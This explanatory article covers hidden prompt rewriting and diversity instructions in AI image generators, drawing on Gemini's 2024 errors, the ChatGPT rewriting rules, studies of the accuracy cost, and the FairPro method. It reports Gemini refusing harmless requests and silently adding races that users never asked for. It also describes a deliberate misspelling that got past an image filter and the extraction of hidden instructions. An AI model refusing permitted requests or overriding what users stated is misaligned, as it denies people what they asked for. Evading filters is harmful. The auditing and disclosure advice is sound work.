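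A language model can make mistakes when it repeats its instructions, so the exact wording is uncertain. But a month later, Conitzer found that the rule was gone and the pictures had visibly changed. OpenAI had adopted equal shares as a target and then dropped it, in instructions that users weren't meant to read.

Small differences in wording still mattered that spring. ChatGPT added diversity to the prompt "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people", and the ten pictures Baum and Villasenor made from the shorter prompt showed little diversity.

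Developers also complained that rewriting changed who appeared in their images. One was building a journaling app that illustrated stories from his childhood, including one about a boy on a farm with his parents and brother. The system added Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian and Black people, according to his forum post, *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*. His prompt didn't specify anyone's ethnicity, but the story was about real people he remembered.

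Rewriting can also make it harder for users to get the specific image they want. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. The figure covers all kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't measure the effect of diversity instructions alone.

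Rewriting is now routine in many products. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt before the image tool draws anything. In xAI's equivalent tool, the language model writes the image prompt itself, though developers who already have an exact prompt can send it straight to the image model. Microsoft tells DALL·E 3 customers on its cloud service that they can't turn rewriting off.

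### Gemini's popes and soldiers

In early February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini began drawing people. Within three weeks, users were sharing plainly wrong pictures. Quartz reported that one user asked for an "image of a pope" and received a woman and a Black man. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reported that others got Black Founding Fathers, or gay couples when they had asked for straight ones.

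The most notorious pictures came from a request for "a 1943 German Solidier", misspelled on purpose to get around a filter that blocked pictures of Nazis. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes results that appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniform. Asking for accuracy didn't necessarily help. Gizmodo's *Google Pauses Gemini's Image Generator After It Was Accused of Being Racist* reports that a prompt for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" produced Black and Indigenous people. Gemini also refused some requests, including one for a white couple.

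On Wednesday 21 February, Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark". On Thursday it suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, and on Friday it published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), in which Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, describes two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

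Raghavan thought a request for football players should produce a mix of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for a particular historical setting should produce what it describes. He didn't say whether the tuning had changed the prompts, the model's weights or both. A hidden instruction like ChatGPT's could have produced the same pictures, but Google hasn't confirmed that it used one.

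The Gemini popes and the Pope in the puffer jacket are both false pictures of a pope. Pablo Xavier asked for the jacket, but the Gemini user didn't ask for a woman or a Black man. The soldiers combine both cases, since the user chose the uniform and evaded the filter, and Gemini supplied the race. A better filter could have stopped the request, but only Google could correct what its system added to it.

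Gemini began generating pictures of people again in August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers writing in English. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it had improved its test prompts and had people try harder to provoke failures, but it didn't publish results for historical accuracy. Gemini still wouldn't generate pictures of children or photorealistic, identifiable individuals. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that some free users could generate pictures of people again in February 2025, a year after the suspension.

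### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such instructions make images historically inaccurate. Its benchmark has 756 entries, each naming a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

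The researchers had DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 draw each group, with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then sorted the faces into seven racial groups. One measure is the share of the seven that the picture gets right, either by including a group that was there or by leaving out one that wasn't. The other is excess diversity:

$$\text{excess} = \text{average of } \frac{g_{\text{picture}} - g_{\text{history}}}{7}$$

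where $g$ is the number of racial groups present. These are the results for DALL·E 3 on the 600 entries about race, averaged over two versions of the instruction:

| Prompt | Groups right | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 29.7% |
| Diversity instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 22.3% |
| Diversity instruction and facts recalled by a language model | 63.5% | 24.1% |
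| Diversity instruction and facts looked up in Wikipedia | 69.0% | 14.7% |

The average picture contained about 1.3 racial groups too many without the instruction and 2.1 too many with it. Some of the excess may come from the software, which can add a group to the count by misclassifying a single face. DALL·E 3's rewriting may also have added diversity to the plain prompts, in which case a diversity instruction adds more excess groups than the table suggests.

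The paper's main results are an 11.03% loss of accuracy and a 181.66% increase in divergence from the historical level of diversity. The second figure is the average of a rise of about 57% for race and about 307% for gender. The race results are safer to cite, because the gender figure started from a very low base and one row of the gender results is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

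The instruction explicitly asked for diversity, so DALL·E 3 was partly just following it. The experiment measures the effect of a developer adding the same words to every prompt, whatever its subject. Looking up the facts first more than reversed the damage, but this method had an advantage in the test because it searched Wikipedia with the same queries the researchers had used to create the correct answers.

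Greater variety doesn't have to reduce accuracy, as GPT-4o's score on OpenAI's historical prompts showed.

### When the text layer adds the bias

A language model that reads the prompt can introduce stereotypes even when nobody has asked it to change anything. Park and colleagues tested this in a study from December 2025, which they later revised. They wrote 1,024 prompts by giving each of 256 occupations four levels of detail:

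- the occupation alone, such as "A botanist"
- the occupation with one attribute, such as "An Asian botanist"
- the same with an activity, such as listening to music
- a long description that a language model wrote from the occupation

Eight models generated ten images for each prompt. Four (SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) process prompts with a language model. The other four, two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of FLUX.1, use simpler text encoders. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, except for any attribute the prompt specified. The bias score runs from 0, for equal shares, to 1.

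On average, the systems with a language model were more skewed at every level of detail, but the difference is modest and depends on the labeller. With InternVL3 as the labeller, SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image scored 0.862 and 0.867, while the four models without a language model scored between 0.806 and 0.842. With GPT-4o, one of the FLUX.1 models scored 0.886, higher than SANA1.5's 0.859. The two groups also differ in ways other than the language model.

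A better test is to remove the system prompt from a model and change nothing else. This lowered the bias score only from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA1.5, where the score for gender rose slightly. The default system prompts therefore seem to add a little bias, but most of the bias must come from elsewhere.

None of these default instructions mentions gender. Qwen-Image's asks for a description of the "color, shape, size, texture, quantity, text, and spatial relationships" of what is in the picture. To see how such a text could matter, Park and colleagues compared the numbers that represent each occupation, $o$, with average representations of male words, $g_m$, and female words, $g_f$:

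$$B(o) = \cos(g_m, o) - \cos(g_f, o)$$

A positive $B$ means that the occupation is closer to the male words. Without the system prompt, $B$ was closer to zero on average.

They also had the language model turn its internal representation of neutral prompts back into text. The text often contained gendered words, and its demographic details matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if three-quarters of the texts and three-quarters of the pictures were male, they would match 62.5% of the time by chance.

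Most of these systems pass the language model's internal representations directly to the image network without writing out a new prompt, so text decoded from those representations only indicates what they may contain. In Qwen-Image, the system prompt affects the result, but an auditor won't find a rewritten prompt.

### FairPro

Park and colleagues' repair, FairPro, writes a new system prompt for every request. It works as follows:

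1. The software inserts the user's prompt into a fixed set of instructions and gives them to the language model already built into the image generator.
2. The language model considers which stereotypes, cultural assumptions or lack of diversity could result from that prompt.
3. It writes a new system prompt that addresses these problems.
4. It reads the user's original prompt again, this time under the new system prompt.
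5. The image network draws the picture as usual.

For "A female data engineer", the new system prompt should leave her gender alone and encourage variety in her age, ethnicity and appearance.

| Measure | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall bias | 0.902 → 0.844 | 0.876 → 0.790 |
| Gender bias | 0.925 → 0.816 | 0.906 → 0.771 |
| Age bias | 0.978 → 0.958 | 0.946 → 0.933 |
| Prompt following (GenEval) | 0.877 → 0.874 | 0.785 → 0.784 |
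| Extra time per picture | 1.58 seconds (5%) | 1.63 seconds (23%) |

With FairPro, the bias scores fell but stayed high, especially for age. Prompt following hardly changed on GenEval, which mainly tests whether objects appear as requested. On the plain occupation prompts, SANA1.5's CLIP score fell from 0.275 to 0.262, which means its images matched those prompts somewhat less closely. FairPro still takes far less work than fine-tuning, since a developer can add it to a finished model without training.

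Simpler versions worked less well. Using the same fairness instruction for every prompt raised the bias score from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that a rewriter needs to know which stereotype to avoid. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the system prompt barely changed the bias and could lose the subject. In one example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which could equally describe a nurse.

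FairPro's instructions call for "globally inclusive" descriptions and don't mention history. Park and colleagues tested it on occupations and on general prompts from another benchmark, but not on prompts about popes or Founding Fathers. A developer who used it without adding a check for historical facts could repeat Google's mistake.

### What to keep and what to vary

A workable rule is to keep what the user stated, keep what history fixes, and vary only what is left. It gives different results for these three prompts:

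| Prompt | Keep | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| "A female firefighter in her fifties" | Her gender, age and job, which the user stated | Ethnicity, build, setting |
| "The crew of Apollo 11 boarding their rocket" | The three astronauts' identities, which history fixes | Nothing about who they are |
| "A plumber fixing a sink" | The job and the task | Gender, age, ethnicity, build |

Attributes the user specifies should take priority. If someone asks for a Black woman playing Neil Armstrong in a school play, the system should draw her. If the user leaves an attribute open, the rewriter should check whether the prompt refers to particular people, an office, or a time and place that determines it. For example, "a pope" implies a man even though it doesn't name anyone, because every pope has been a man. If the language model is unsure, it can look up the facts, as in Wan and colleagues' best method.

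When a prompt asks for a plumber, ordinary software should pick the person's attributes at random from the target distribution and give them to the language model to include in the description. A language model that handles one request at a time can't tell whether the last hundred plumbers were men. Random selection also lets the developer change the target by editing a few numbers and check that the added words match it.

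The childhood farm is harder because the family has a real ethnicity, but the system has no record of it. Inventing an ethnicity for each member of the family is the worst choice. Leaving them undescribed is better, although the picture will then follow the model's default. The app could also ask the user once and save the answer. Android Authority reports that Google lets Gemini tailor pictures to data the user has linked, such as Google Photos. That could produce a family that looks right, if the user is willing to share the photos.

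A developer should test the three parts of the rule separately, using prompts with stated attributes, prompts with historical subjects, and open descriptions. The developer should report an error rate for the first two and a distance from the target for the third. Some test prompts should contain no people, to check whether the rewriter adds them.

### Finding hidden rewriting, and telling users about it

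The easiest way to detect rewriting is to read the final prompt. OpenAI's programming interface returns it in a field called "revised_prompt", and Microsoft's does the same for DALL·E 3. An auditor should save it with every picture, because the same request can produce a different rewrite each time.

If a product doesn't show the final prompt but the company allows direct access to its image model, as xAI does, an auditor can send the same requests to the product and to the model. If the people pictured differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the layers between the user and the model. For an open model such as Qwen-Image, an auditor can run an equivalent test by generating pictures with and without the system prompt, using the same random seeds.

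Baio's unfinished sign still works as a quick check for words added to the end of a prompt. The test has to be repeated because the system may change only some requests. If it adds a word to one prompt in ten, and an added word always appears on the sign, the word will be missing from all 30 pictures in a set about 4% of the time. A blank or harmless sign doesn't rule out rewriting, since a language model that rewrites the whole prompt can make up text for the sign.

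Asking a chatbot for its instructions, as Leben did, can suggest what to look for, but the answer needs to be checked against pictures because it may be made up.

Companies should tell users when a system has changed their prompt, show them the version it used, and point out any gender, age or ethnicity it added. Returning that text only to developers isn't enough, because people using their apps may never see it. Users should also be able to edit the new prompt or turn the rewriting off, which would have solved the journaling developer's problem. For systems that produce no rewritten text, the company can publish the system prompt and the target distribution instead. A user who asks for a plumber and gets a woman would then know whether the model drew her by default or the company chose to include her.
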